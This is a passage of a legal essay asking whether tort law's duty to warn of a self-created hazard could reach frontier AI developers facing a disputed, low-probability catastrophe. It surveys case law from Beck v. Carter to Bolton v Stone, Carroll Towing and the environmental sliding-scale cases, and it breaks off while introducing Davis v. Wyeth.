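# Whether a Low-Probability, Disputed Catastrophe Can Trigger a Legal Duty to Warn

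## The duty to warn of a danger one has created

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell people about a danger so that they can protect themselves. Manufacturers often owe it to their customers and doctors to their patients. Strangers can also owe it to each other, usually because one of them created the danger. For example, a builder who digs a pit beside a busy alley has to cover, fence or mark it. The duty belongs to negligence, the part of tort law (civil wrongs for which courts award compensation) that deals with carelessness. Judges in England, the United States and other common-law countries developed it case by case, mostly from accidents in which somebody was already hurt and the cause was clear.

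It is much less clear whether the duty extends to a catastrophe that may never happen and that experts disagree about. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the obvious test case today. The older cases come first because the answer depends on how much of their reasoning applies to AI developers.

### Strangers and the people who endanger them

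People generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. Abraham and Kendrick (2019), in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, give the example of a pedestrian who steps in front of a car: the driver must take reasonable care to avoid him, but a bystander who could pull him back to the kerb need not do so. Justice Kruger (2021), writing for the Supreme Court of California in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, restated the principle that a person who did not create a peril is generally not liable for failing to protect others from it, and that people ordinarily need not warn those endangered by someone else's conduct.

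Many continental European countries, by contrast, punish people who fail to help when they safely could. Kruger gives the common law's reasons for not requiring help. People should be free to choose whether to help a stranger; courts would struggle to set a standard of unselfishness; and if fifty people watch a man drown, it is hard to write a workable rule about which of them should pay. These reasons have little force against someone who created the danger.

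Some exceptions to the rule depend on a relationship, such as that of a school to its pupils or an innkeeper to guests, and others on a promise or an undertaking to help. A frontier AI developer has no such tie to most of the people a catastrophe would affect, so a stranger's claim has to rest on the exception for people who create the danger. Under this created-hazard rule, someone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, often by warning them. The American version appears in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the case law. Lords Leggatt and Burrows (2024), writing for the UK Supreme Court in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, described the duty as one not to expose others to risks that are both unreasonable and reasonably foreseeable, and both qualifications matter when the harm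 is improbable.

The duty applies even if the original conduct was blameless. A driver whose car stalls through no fault of her own must still take reasonable care to protect oncoming traffic.

### An excavation, a fire and an icy road

The excavation cases show how the rule grew by limiting a landowner's freedom. In *Beck v. Carter*, an 1877 decision of New York's highest court, Andrews started from the principle that an owner may dig on his own land and need not fence the hole for people who have no right to be there. In one old English case, a mare strayed from the highway into a pit on waste land, and her owner recovered nothing. Beck, however, was walking along an alley on a dark night when he stepped aside to avoid an omnibus and fell into an excavation that the defendant had dug to light a cellar. The boards that once covered it were gone. The hole was at least ten feet inside the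 defendant's lot, but nothing marked the boundary and the public had walked across that ground for years. Andrews thought it "very probable that injury would occur" if the hole stayed open, and held that the defendant had to protect it.

A person who creates a danger does not always have a duty to warn of it. In the Pennsylvania case *Yania v. Bigan* (Jones, 1959), Bigan operated a strip mine with a trench that held eight to ten feet of water. Yania, who also ran a mine, came on business, jumped into the trench from a wall at least sixteen feet high and drowned. His widow alleged that Bigan had taunted him into jumping, had failed to warn him and had failed to pull him out. The court rejected all three claims. It treated the jump as the free act of a competent adult, and it found no duty to warn because the water was as obvious to Yania as to Bigan. Since Bigan was not legally responsible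 for Yania's peril, he had no duty to rescue him either. The decision is harsh, but it shows that the duty to warn concerns dangers that the other person may not see.

In fire cases, it is often hard to say who created the danger. Leggatt and Burrows discuss three English claims against fire brigades, which the Court of Appeal decided together. In Hampshire, firefighters turned off a burning building's sprinklers, and the fire spread out of control and destroyed the premises. In London, a crew left after some small fires had gone out, without inspecting the adjacent premises, where a fire later broke out. In West Yorkshire, firefighters could not get enough water to save a chapel. Only the Hampshire brigade was liable. It had made the fire worse, though it had not lit it, whereas the other two brigades had left the owners no worse off than if nobody had come. Creating a danger therefore includes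 making an existing one worse.

The clearest case on warning is *Montgomery v. National Convoy & Trucking Co* (Baker, 1938), which arose from a road accident in South Carolina. In December 1936, sleet was freezing on the highway between Charlotte and Spartanburg. A National Convoy truck stalled while climbing a long hill and began to slide back, so its driver jackknifed it across his side of the road to stop it. A second truck, belonging to Frank G. North, Inc., stalled while trying to pass and blocked the rest of the road. About fifteen minutes later, Montgomery's car came over the crest from the other direction at no more than twenty miles an hour. Her chauffeur saw the trucks from about fifty feet away. He braked and shifted into reverse, but the car slid into them.

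There was evidence of flares burning beside the trucks. There were none at the top of the hill, the only place where a warning could have done any good, and although several people had gathered at the scene nobody asked them to flag down traffic. The jury awarded Montgomery the full $3,000 she had asked for, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Even if the companies had blocked the road without any negligence, Baker held, they were liable if they failed to give a warning where it could reasonably be expected to work. He relied on *Love Pender v. The National Convoy and Trucking Company* (1934), in which North Carolina's Supreme Court had reached the same conclusion about a trailer stuck across a road below a curve. (National Convoy was a defendant in that case as well.)

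The accident in *Tindall* was almost the same, but the negligence claim failed because the police had not created the danger. Early one morning in March 2014, a motorist named Kendall skidded on black ice in southern England and ended up in a ditch. Police officers came, put out a "slow" sign, swept up the debris, took the sign away and left. Some twenty minutes later another driver lost control on the same ice, and he and Malcolm Tindall died in a head-on collision. Leggatt and Burrows called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public, but it did not give Tindall's widow a claim in negligence.

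Her lawyers also argued that the police had left the road more dangerous than before, because Kendall had been trying to warn other drivers and stopped when the officers arrived. The judges accepted that a person who foreseeably puts off a rescuer makes matters worse. But the officers neither knew nor had reason to know that Kendall had been warning anybody. They saw him only as an injured man who needed an ambulance. Because they could not have foreseen that their arrival would increase the danger, causing that increase was not enough to create a duty.

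### An exception, or ordinary negligence?

Abraham and Kendrick think the created-hazard rule is plain negligence, though lawyers usually present it as an exception to the no-rescue rule. A golfer who has already hit the ball when a stranger appears in its path must shout a warning, just as a driver who sees a pedestrian step out must brake. Textbooks classify only the golfer's duty as an exceptional "affirmative duty", but in both cases a person began something harmless, it became dangerous to someone, and reasonable care then required a further step.

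Leggatt and Burrows reason similarly about a driver who forgets to set the handbrake and lets the car roll down a hill. Forgetting looks like an omission, but it is part of the activity of driving, and without the driving there would have been no damage. On this approach, a developer could not avoid a duty to warn just by describing its silence as a failure to act. The silence would be part of training and releasing a model, and the duty would depend on whether that activity created the danger.

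Courts rarely cite the exception by name. In a 2025 review for the online journal Jotwell, Nora Freeman Engstrom summarises work by Jonathan Cardi, Ashton Jenne and Chance Villarreal, who found that 32 American jurisdictions have adopted it but that only Texas and West Virginia cite it often. Everywhere else, fewer than ten cases have relied on it. Cardi and his co-authors suspect that lawyers and judges may not know about the exception or may think it too vague. If Abraham and Kendrick are right, another possible reason is that judges can often reach the same result through ordinary negligence. A claimant whose case involves an unusual hazard will therefore find plenty of authority for the principle but few decisions that explain how it applies.

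### What a claimant has to prove

A negligence claim has four elements, and a claimant who fails on any one of them loses.

A defendant owes a duty if the law required them to take care for the safety of someone in the claimant's position. Judges decide whether a duty existed, and they will normally find one if the defendant created the risk. Even then, they may narrow the duty for policy reasons, such as the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community and the availability of insurance. Abraham and Kendrick mention a 1985 New York decision that limited a power company's liability for injuries in a city-wide blackout to people who had a contract with it. That decision is relevant where there are millions of potential victims.

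In Engstrom's account, a duty only makes liability possible. Breach depends on whether the defendant did what a reasonable person would have done. A stranded motorist who owes other drivers a duty may still act reasonably by staying put and doing nothing, given the state of the road. The truck companies in *Montgomery* had put out flares near their trucks, but the jury could find that this was not enough.

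The breach must have caused the harm. Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In a warning case, they ask whether the claimant would have escaped if the defendant had given the warning. Montgomery had evidence that a signal at the crest would have saved her. The companies blamed the ice, as an act of God, but Baker held that this defence works only when the natural event is the sole cause. Courts also refuse compensation for consequences too remote from the breach, a limit that American lawyers call proximate cause.

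The last element, damage, requires the claimant to have suffered a harm that the law compensates. Montgomery met it because she was injured when her car hit the trucks. If her car had stopped a foot short of them, the companies would have been just as careless, but she would have had no collision injury to sue over.

### From the hill to the laboratory

Suppose a frontier AI developer trains a new system. Some qualified experts believe that systems of this kind could contribute to the deaths of a very large number of people, and equally qualified experts believe that they could not. Evidence would have to establish how many experts hold each view and what odds they give. The developer knows about the disagreement, and its rivals are training similar systems. A woman who has never used any of these systems says that the developer should have warned her.

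If training the system creates a danger, the developer looks more like the truck companies than the police officers, because the training is its own conduct. But the harm differs from that of an unguarded excavation in that it is unlikely, its mechanism is disputed, nobody has yet suffered it, and many firms contribute to it.

The low probability of harm matters mainly to whether someone breached the duty. Andrews expected someone to fall into the hole, and a car that passed the crest of the South Carolina hill could not stop, so neither judge had to consider a danger that would probably never hurt anybody. A reasonable person ignores many remote possibilities, but perhaps not when the loss would be enormous and giving a warning would be a small burden.

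A disputed risk, one whose existence or size qualified experts contest, raises a problem about knowledge. In *Montgomery*, no expert was needed to explain the danger of a car on ice, which Baker called self-evident. In *Tindall*, one argument for liability failed because the police had no reason to foresee the effect of their own presence. A developer that has read serious researchers' warnings cannot make quite the same defence. It can argue that other serious researchers told it the danger was imaginary, but none of these cases settles whether that defence would succeed.

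The woman in the example also lacks the fourth element, injury. All the successful claimants above went to court after a fall, a fire or a collision, but she faces an unrealised risk, meaning one that has not yet caused any injury. Waiting for an injury is a poor solution when the feared event might kill the claimants and might leave no working court to hear any survivors.

The number of firms complicates both duty and causation. On duty, Leggatt and Burrows compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. A developer could reply that the world would face much the same danger from its competitors without it. On causation, it could add that its own warning would have changed nothing while the others stayed silent. *Montgomery* gives a claimant some help, because Baker put National Convoy in the same position as its co-defendant even though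 its truck did not block the plaintiff's lane. But that case involved only two trucks, both on the same hill and in front of the plaintiff when she crashed.

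## What counts as a danger

Nobody had to define "danger" in the cases about pits, fires and icy roads, because anyone could see the hazard. But a court considering a hazard that experts suspect, or that someone may build next year, would have to start from the wording of the created-hazard rule.

### The wording

The American Law Institute, the association of judges, lawyers and academics that publishes the Restatements, has written the rule three times. The 1965 version is § 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Bradley J. Domagala vs. Eric Rolland, et al* (2011) quotes in full. The section applies to a person who does something and later "realizes or should realize" that the act "has created an unreasonable risk of causing physical harm to another". That person must take reasonable care to stop the risk from "taking effect". This duty applies even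 if they had no reason to expect the risk when they acted.

"Physical harm" excludes purely financial loss, and "unreasonable" excludes the ordinary risks that come with almost anything people do. West Virginia follows this version. *Speedway LLC v. Deborah L. Jarrett* (2023), decided by the state's Supreme Court of Appeals, explains that judges there weigh how foreseeable and likely an injury is, how hard it would be to guard against, and the consequences of putting that burden on the defendant.

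The words about realising set when the duty begins, which may be well after the act. Engstrom's review in Jotwell quotes the original text of 1934, which named two ways innocent conduct can turn out to be dangerous: "a change of circumstances" and "fuller knowledge". A car that stalls on a hill is an example of changed circumstances, since it endangered nobody until it stopped. In cases of fuller knowledge, the danger was there from the start. Engstrom adapts an old illustration in which Mel lends his car to a neighbour, reasonably believing it to be sound. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish. If he doesn't tell the neighbour and the brakes fail the next day, he may be liable for the neighbour's injuries, although he did nothing wrong in lending the car. Similarly, a doctor who fitted a patient with a Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before its dangers were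 known must warn her once they are.

The newest version, § 39 of the Restatement (Third), dates from 2012. It applies when someone's earlier conduct creates a "continuing risk" of physical harm, meaning one that outlasts the conduct, such as a road left blocked after a skid. The harm must also be "of a type characteristic of the conduct". In the Restatement's example, a man takes a friend to a basketball game, and the friend falls down the stairs. The friend would not have been there without the invitation, but the host has no duty under § 39 to help him because falling on stairs is not a characteristic risk of being taken to a game. Section 39 does not mention what the defendant knew, but ignorance would still matter in deciding whether the defendant took reasonable care.

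Both modern versions cover blameless conduct because the fault lies in the later failure to act. In the Nebraska case *Simonsen v. Thorin*, a driver knocked a trolley pole across a road without negligence. He was still liable for failing to protect others from it, as a Texas court noted in *Buchanan v. Rose* (on Counsel Stack).

Both versions mention reasonable care but not warnings. In *Domagala*, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a warning is one way of taking care, so a jury may excuse a defendant who gave none but reduced the danger by other means. But if a defendant has a specific duty to warn, based on a special relationship, silence alone can be a breach.

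### Where courts accept the rule

The Minnesota judges surveyed other states in 2011 and found few supreme courts that had cited § 321 favourably in a majority opinion: those of Alaska, New Hampshire, South Carolina, West Virginia and Wisconsin. Courts in California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Texas had rejected or distinguished it, or declined to adopt or extend it. Critics found it vague and too broad. One Pennsylvania court objected that tort law can shape behaviour only if it makes clear what people may and may not do. Minnesota also declined to adopt the section.

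Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal reach a much higher total of thirty-one jurisdictions in the published version of *The Paradox of Continuing Risk* (2025). The draft that Engstrom reviewed counted thirty-two. They include a jurisdiction if even one court there has applied the rule and none has rejected it.

Texas shows why such counts need care. In *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell*, on Justia, a smoker's family relied on § 321 among many other grounds, and the state's Supreme Court declined to adopt it. Yet Texas courts often cite the created-hazard rule and have their own version of it, from *Buchanan*. That version requires a person who "negligently creates a dangerous situation" to do something to prevent injury to others. It is narrower than § 321 because it covers only dangers created negligently. Texas appeal courts were still quoting the decision in 2015 and 2016, according to Go Syfert's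 *Buchanan v. Rose, 159 S.W.2d 109 (Tex. 1942)*. Under *Buchanan*, people also don't have to report every known defect that their normal use leaves in a road.

Whether a state's courts adopt § 39 depends partly on how they view the Third Restatement as a whole. Iowa's Supreme Court has applied the Restatement's duty provisions, while Arizona's rejected its duty framework in *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018). A claimant in Arizona must base a duty on a recognised relationship or on public policy, which leaves little room for § 39.

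### A tired railwayman and a drowsy shop worker

West Virginia adopted the language of § 321 in *Robertson v. LeMaster* (1983), which the state's Supreme Court of Appeals recounts in *Speedway*. A railway company kept a worker named LeMaster at heavy manual labour for twenty-seven hours after a derailment. His foreman refused his repeated requests to go home. When the company released him, he fell asleep with a lit cigarette in his hand while a colleague drove him to his car. The company had offered other crew members a lift home. LeMaster then drove himself home, fell asleep on the fifty-mile journey and injured the people who sued.

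The railway argued that it had no duty to control an off-duty employee. The court considered this irrelevant because the claim concerned what the company had done before the crash, when it exhausted LeMaster and then sent him out onto the highway. That conduct was enough to create a duty to other motorists, even though the railway had no relationship with them.

The same court refused to find a duty in *Speedway*. Brandy Liggett, three days into a job at a Speedway store, nodded off three times during her shift, once while standing. A colleague told the manager that Liggett should not drive home. Liggett said she was tired but turned down an offer to leave early, and the manager later asked her to stay an extra hour. After work she crossed the centre line and killed a motorcyclist, Kevin Jarrett. She had taken illegally bought prescription drugs before work and again, secretly, in the store's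 bathroom. The jury put 30% of the fault on Speedway, making it liable for more than $2 million. The judges reversed the verdict because the store's staff had only let her drive her own car and had not contributed to her condition.

An earlier refusal, *Overbaugh v. McCutcheon* (1990), is harder to reconcile with *Robertson*. An employer gave free alcohol to guests at a party, and an employee who had drunk too much left and caused a fatal crash. Although the employer had supplied the drink, the court found no affirmative conduct that created an unreasonable risk. It also found that the employer had no real control over the employee, who had left despite being told to wait for a lift.

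*Domagala* shows that a claimant who cannot rely on § 321 may still establish a duty. Eric Rolland was landscaping a relative's garden with a skid loader, a small digging machine with interchangeable attachments. To dislodge a stone, he shook the heavy bucket while it hung from one of its two pins. Bradley Domagala walked up, removed the stone and released the remaining lever. The bucket fell on his foot, and he lost three toes. The lower courts found a duty under § 321. The Supreme Court instead found one under ordinary negligence, because Rolland had created a foreseeable risk, and ordered a new trial.

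### What the old cases have in common

The classic cases share five features. The danger was a physical condition, such as a hole or a blocked road. People knew where it was and how it would hurt somebody. The victims had little notice, and the person who created the danger usually knew more about it than they did. Not all of these features are part of the legal rule, since courts hear only about accidents that lead to lawsuits.

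The rule requires a risk of physical harm, but the risk need not come from an object fixed in the ground. In *LeMaster*, it came from a tired driver. The source must actually be dangerous, however. A separate opinion in a 2013 Supreme Court of Iowa case referred to an earlier decision, *McCormick*, in which the court held that the defendant had not created a "risk of physical harm" because there was no evidence of any defect in the defendant's electrical work.

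A danger can also count when nobody knows where it will occur. Nobody could have predicted where on those fifty miles LeMaster would fall asleep. The location matters more to whether a warning would work, as it did at the crest of the hill in *Montgomery*.

Courts require some idea of how the harm would come about. The Minnesota Supreme Court asks whether the specific danger was objectively reasonable to expect, not merely conceivable. But the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen if an ordinary careful person would have seen that an accident was possible. Section 39 likewise refers to a type of harm, not a particular sequence of events. A claimant has a reasonable argument if they can describe the type of accident but not each step, though probably not if they can say only that something terrible might happen.

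A danger seems to count even if the harm is slow to arrive. The cars in *Montgomery* and *Tindall* crashed within about twenty minutes, but neither Restatement section sets a time limit, and a doctor's duty to a patient with a Dalkon Shield could begin long after the operation. If anything, a slow danger weakens the defendant's case, because the defendant has more time to do something about it.

The creator's superior knowledge is the most awkward of the five. The duty under Section 321 depends on what the defendant realised or should have realised, not on whether the victim knew less. Domagala had watched Rolland change the attachments at least twice and knew what the levers did, but Rolland still owed him reasonable care. A warning, though, is useful only to someone who lacks the information. The Oregon Supreme Court (1975) held that a defendant need not warn motorists about smoke they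 would see for themselves on a highway, and thought that signs would not have prevented the crash. But it said that sending smoke across a road could still be negligent, even towards a driver who knew about it. So the victim's knowledge may make a warning unnecessary even though the danger remains.

### Every danger is a matter of odds

The companies would have needed to put a warning on the hill in South Carolina even if no car had come over the crest before someone moved the trucks. That might have happened if Montgomery had stayed at home because of the sleet.

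The argument for extending the rule to speculative hazards starts from the fact that all dangers are probabilistic. Courts already impose duties on people whose conduct may hurt nobody, and both Restatement sections use the word "risk", which means a chance of harm. So a court that accepts one uncertain step between the conduct and the injury should not object in principle to a second.

The chance of harm is the chance that a hazard exists multiplied by the chance that it will injure someone if it does. Suppose one hazard certainly exists and has a one in a thousand chance of injuring someone. Another has a one in ten chance of existing and, if it exists, a one in a hundred chance of injuring someone. The chance of harm is one in a thousand in both cases, so the people nearby have as much reason to want a warning about the second hazard as about the first.

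The reply is that the truck was certainly there. Drivers have long experience of blocked roads on icy hills, and a jury can use it to judge how likely a crash was. When it is unknown whether the hazard exists, there may be no such experience, and the "one chance in ten" may be only somebody's opinion. *McCormick* supports this reply, because the absence of a defect defeated the duty and the court did not treat it as one more probability to multiply. Another objection is that the duty would be vague, because if every suspicion counted as a danger, few people could tell in advance when they had to warn.

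This is a good reply about proof, but it goes too far if it means that nobody has to act on a suspicion. Mel did not know that his brakes were faulty. He had only his wife's remark, which could have been wrong, but in the illustration he is still liable for keeping quiet. His neighbour can recover because the brakes then failed, which proved that the hazard existed. If the brakes had been sound and the neighbour had crashed for some other reason, Mel would not have been liable for his silence. Defendants therefore have to act on the evidence they have beforehand, and the accident usually provides the rest of the proof. Anyone who sues before an accident has to find that proof elsewhere.

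### A shell, a chemical and a machine

People call a hazard "speculative" when it may cause no harm, when it may not exist, or when nobody has made it yet. These are very different cases under the wording of the rule.

A hazard can count as a danger even if it may never hurt anyone. Suppose a company fires a hundred artillery shells on a test range beside a public footpath, and its staff count ninety-nine explosions. The last shell lies buried near the path, where it may stay for a century without going off. Both § 321 and § 39 easily apply, however carefully the company fired. Firing the shell was the company's act, it should have known from the count that a shell was left unexploded, and an explosion is the type of harm one expects from shells. The company could dig up the shell instead of warning walkers. Similarly, in Minnesota's *Zylka v. Leikvoll* (1966), two drivers who had collided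 on a highway had to clear the road or adequately warn other traffic.

Now suppose the staff may have miscounted, so there may be no shell. That possibility helps the company very little, because everybody agrees about what a live shell can do and the only doubt is whether one is there. Like Mel, the company has a specific reason to suspect a familiar danger, and a sensible firm would keep people off the path while it searched.

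A suspected toxin raises a deeper doubt, about whether it is dangerous to people at all. Suppose a factory has lawfully released a compound for twenty years into a river that supplies a town. One laboratory then finds that high doses cause tumours in rats, and a second finds no effect. Nobody knows whether the compound can harm a person who drinks the water, and searching the river will not settle this because everyone agrees that the compound is there.

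Section 321 can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the factory must realise that the compound is dangerous, and because a person can only realise something true, no duty began if the compound is harmless. On the second, the factory only has to realise that there is a risk, and a risk can be real on today's evidence even if later research dispels it. The phrase "should realize" favours the second reading, since it holds the factory to what a careful person would conclude from the evidence. Engstrom's example of the doctor supports the first, because the doctor's duty starts once the device's risks have become apparent. The choice between the readings matters much more before the compound has made people ill than after.

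Minnesota's test falls between the two. A single disputed study on rats may show only a conceivable possibility of harm, while several consistent studies might make harm objectively reasonable to expect. The rule can therefore apply to the factory as evidence accumulates, but its wording doesn't specify how much evidence a claimant needs.

Suppose an engineering firm has drawings for a powerful press that could throw metal across the street if it broke. While the press exists only as drawings, § 321 does not apply, because it covers a person whose act "has created" a risk. Section 39 likewise depends on earlier conduct. If the firm later builds the press and prepares to start it, ordinary negligence is enough to impose a duty. In *Hollinbeck v. Downey*, a 1962 Minnesota case, a golfer about to hit balls towards a caddy on the practice fairway had to warn the caddy or wait until the caddy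 was safe. Similarly, the firm can protect its neighbours by leaving the press switched off, and it has little to warn them about until it decides to start the press.

The question is harder when somebody else will take the last step, for example if the firm sells the drawings. Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020) reproduces a neighbouring section under which an act can be negligent because of what a third person will foreseeably do next. The official comment adds that this section concerns only whether conduct was negligent, not whether there was a duty, so the section alone does not settle the question.

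The outcomes differ according to how much danger the defendant had already created. In *Harper v. Herman* (1993), a guest dived from a boat into shallow water and severed his spinal cord. The Minnesota judges later explained that anchoring a boat in shallow water creates no foreseeable risk and that the guest created the danger by diving. In *Bruce v. Chas. Roberts Air Conditioning* (1990), an Arizona appeal court reasoned that an employee's heavy drinking on his employer's premises had not in itself endangered anybody, but his driving three hours later had. Domagala also took the final step himself by releasing the lever, but he won on the question of duty because the bucket was already hanging from one pin. LeMaster could not hurt anyone until he drove, but his employer had made him dangerous and sent him to his car.

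A firm that sells its drawings to a factory that has already ordered the steel looks more like LeMaster's employer. If the firm only describes the idea at a conference, it looks more like the boat owner, even if someone in the audience later builds the press.

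## How unlikely a harm may be and still require a warning

A court may accept that something is dangerous and still find no breach, because the harm was too unlikely to require a warning. Some judges weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm expected without it. Others ask whether the risk was large enough for a reasonable person to worry about.

### The barge with nobody on board

The best-known version of the weighing approach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines that held six barges to a Manhattan pier. The barges soon broke loose, and the *Anna C* drifted into a tanker whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant, known as a bargee, had gone ashore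 the previous afternoon, and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The *Anna C* tipped over, lost its cargo of flour and sank.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the severity of the harm if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. So if a hazard has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $500, and a reasonable person would spend up to $500 to remove it.

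Hand used his formula, without putting figures into it, to show why no general rule could settle when a bargee may leave his barge. The risk is higher in a storm or a crowded harbour, but the bargee cannot be expected to stay aboard all the time. Hand concluded that in that busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

### The part of the loss that a warning averts

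In its simple form, the formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. Warnings seldom do that. Some people never receive them, some ignore them, and some who obey are hurt anyway. The burden of a warning should therefore be compared with only the part of the expected loss that the warning would avert:

B < s × P × L

Here s is the share averted, from zero to one. Hand divided the damages on the same logic, though he did not write the formula this way. The bargee could not have kept the barges from breaking loose, because the men handling the lines would have ignored him, but he could have found the leak and called for help. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision but lost a third of its claim for the sinking.

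Suppose an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and a court values each life at $10 million. The loss would be $10 trillion and the expected loss $1 billion a year, much more than almost any warning would cost. But a warning is worth only the loss it would avert. If it reached half of those at risk, one in fifty of those reached acted on it, and acting cut their chance of dying by a tenth, it would avert 0.1% of the expected loss and be worth $1 million a year.

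The warning would avert an average of one death every ten years. In almost every year it would save nobody, but in the year of the catastrophe it would save a thousand people out of a million.

The value of the warning changes as follows when the probability and the share averted change:

| Yearly probability | Expected loss per year | Warning averts 10% | Warning averts 0.1% | Warning averts nothing |
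|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | $0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $10,000 | $0 |
| 1 in 100 million | $100,000 | $10,000 | $100 | $0 |

The formula multiplies the probability of the harm by the effectiveness of the warning, so a tenfold increase in either has the same effect. If a warning costs $200,000 a year and the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, the warning is justified if it averts more than 0.02% of the loss. At 1 in a million, it must avert more than 2%. At 1 in 100 million, it would not be justified even if it averted the entire loss.

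In practice, though, the share averted can decide a case by itself. If people can do nothing with the information, the share is zero, and the warning is not worth giving however probable or deadly the harm. A court can assess the share with the same ordinary evidence it hears on the but-for test. A claimant who relies on a huge expected loss but cannot name anything useful she would have done has not shown that the defendant should have warned her.

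### A cricket ball and burning oil

English judges have more often asked whether a risk is big enough to count. The leading case is *Bolton v Stone* (1951), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. In August 1947, a cricket ball hit Miss Stone as she stood in the road outside her house. A batsman had driven it nearly 100 yards, over a fence whose top was 17 feet above the pitch. Players had hit about six balls into the road in 38 years, although a neighbour who lived nearer the cricket ground vaguely recalled five or six reaching his house or yard in the last few years.

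She lost. Lord Porter accepted that the club could foresee such an accident, but he required "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". Lord Reid said that a careful person tries not to create a substantial risk, and would disregard a risk only if it was extremely small. He thought this risk was small enough to disregard, but only just. Lunney, in *Six and out?*, adds that the defendants, unusually, had no liability insurance, and that the importance people attached to cricket weighed in their favour.

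Six balls in 38 years is about one every six years, which allows a rough comparison with the catastrophe above. The yearly chance of an injury would be as low as 1 in 10,000 only if no more than about one in 1,600 of those balls hit someone. The Lords may therefore have excused the club for ignoring a risk no smaller than the one in the example. But a cricket ball usually hurts one person, and it would be odd to let a developer ignore the same odds of a million deaths. The textbook *Clerk and Lindsell on Torts* likewise warns against reading *Bolton* as permission to ignore every unlikely harm, because severity and the cost of precautions also count.

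Lord Reid returned to the subject in a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. The crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil, which later caught fire and damaged two other ships. According to *Wagon Mound No. 2*, in H2O's online casebook, the trial judge found that ships' officers would have thought such oil very difficult to ignite on water, and a fire possible only "in very exceptional circumstances". The judge gave no numerical odds, and he rejected the negligence claim because he found that the damage was not reasonably foreseeable.

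The Privy Council, a court in London that heard appeals from Australia, disagreed in 1966. Lord Reid explained in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* that a reasonable person neglects a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. There was no such reason here, because discharging the oil was a criminal offence and stopping it would have saved money. According to extracts in the case note *The Wagon Mound No.2*, Lord Reid also thought that the ship's engineer probably ought to have known that such oil had caught fire before.

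According to a post in the ODG archive, which holds an academic mailing list's discussions, these cases set thresholds and do not adopt anything like Hand's formula. On this reading, it is generally negligent to expose people to a significant risk, whatever a precaution would cost. Cost matters only for a small but real risk, and anyone may ignore a fanciful one. An unlikely catastrophe would probably belong in the middle group, where a developer would need a good reason for not warning people.

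Other decisions come closer to a balancing test. In *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), Justice Mason of Australia's High Court first asked whether a reasonable person would have foreseen a risk, then weighed its magnitude and probability against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of doing something about it. The House of Lords considered a similar question in *Jolley v Sutton*, where an abandoned boat injured a boy. The Law Gazette reports its view, similar to Justice Mason's, that "reasonably foreseeable" does not mean one fixed level of probability.

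Unlike *Bolton* and the harbour case, the High Court's decision in *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) depended on whether a warning was required. Phoebe Lewis was walking along a path in Battersea Park, London, when a hard cricket ball struck her in the eye. A lower court awarded her almost £17,000 because the council had put up no signs. Teams had played beside the path since at least 1897. The park had at least ten million visits a year, and its chief officer knew of no similar injury elsewhere in the borough since he started work in 1989.

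Mr Justice Stewart reversed the award. He thought an accident unlikely, but he relied just as much on how obvious the danger was. Anyone on the path could see grown men playing cricket and should have assumed they were using a proper ball. A sign might have cost very little, but a reasonable walker would have learned nothing new from it. Lewis said a sign would have made her watch the game, but Stewart suspected she was speaking with hindsight.

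### The sliding scale in environmental law

American courts have gone further in letting severity make up for low probability when they interpret environmental statutes. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping iron-ore waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. A federal appeals court could not find that anyone would probably fall ill, but it thought the evidence justified a reasonable medical concern, and it held that the discharge endangered health under the federal water-pollution statute. It gave the company time to move its waste onto land rather than closing the plant immediately.

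In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency order to reduce lead in petrol. The agency had acted under a section of the Clean Air Act covering emissions that "will endanger" public health, and the manufacturers argued that it first had to prove actual harm. A divided appeals court in Washington upheld the order. The majority treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a grave harm could endanger the public as much as a large chance of a slight one.

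On this sliding scale, the worse the outcome, the less likely it has to be. Hand's formula works the same way, but neither of the two decisions establishes a duty in tort. The judges were interpreting statutes that Congress wrote to protect the public before anyone could prove an injury. An agency can also stop the pollution at its source, so it doesn't have to ask whether a warning would have enabled each person to avoid harm. A claimant can use the two cases to argue that an improbable harm may still be a danger, but she needs other authority to establish a duty to warn her about it.

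### One case in a million

Drug cases provide authority for a duty to warn of very small risks, at least between a manufacturer and the people who take its product. The clearest is the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968). In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of thirty-nine, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down.

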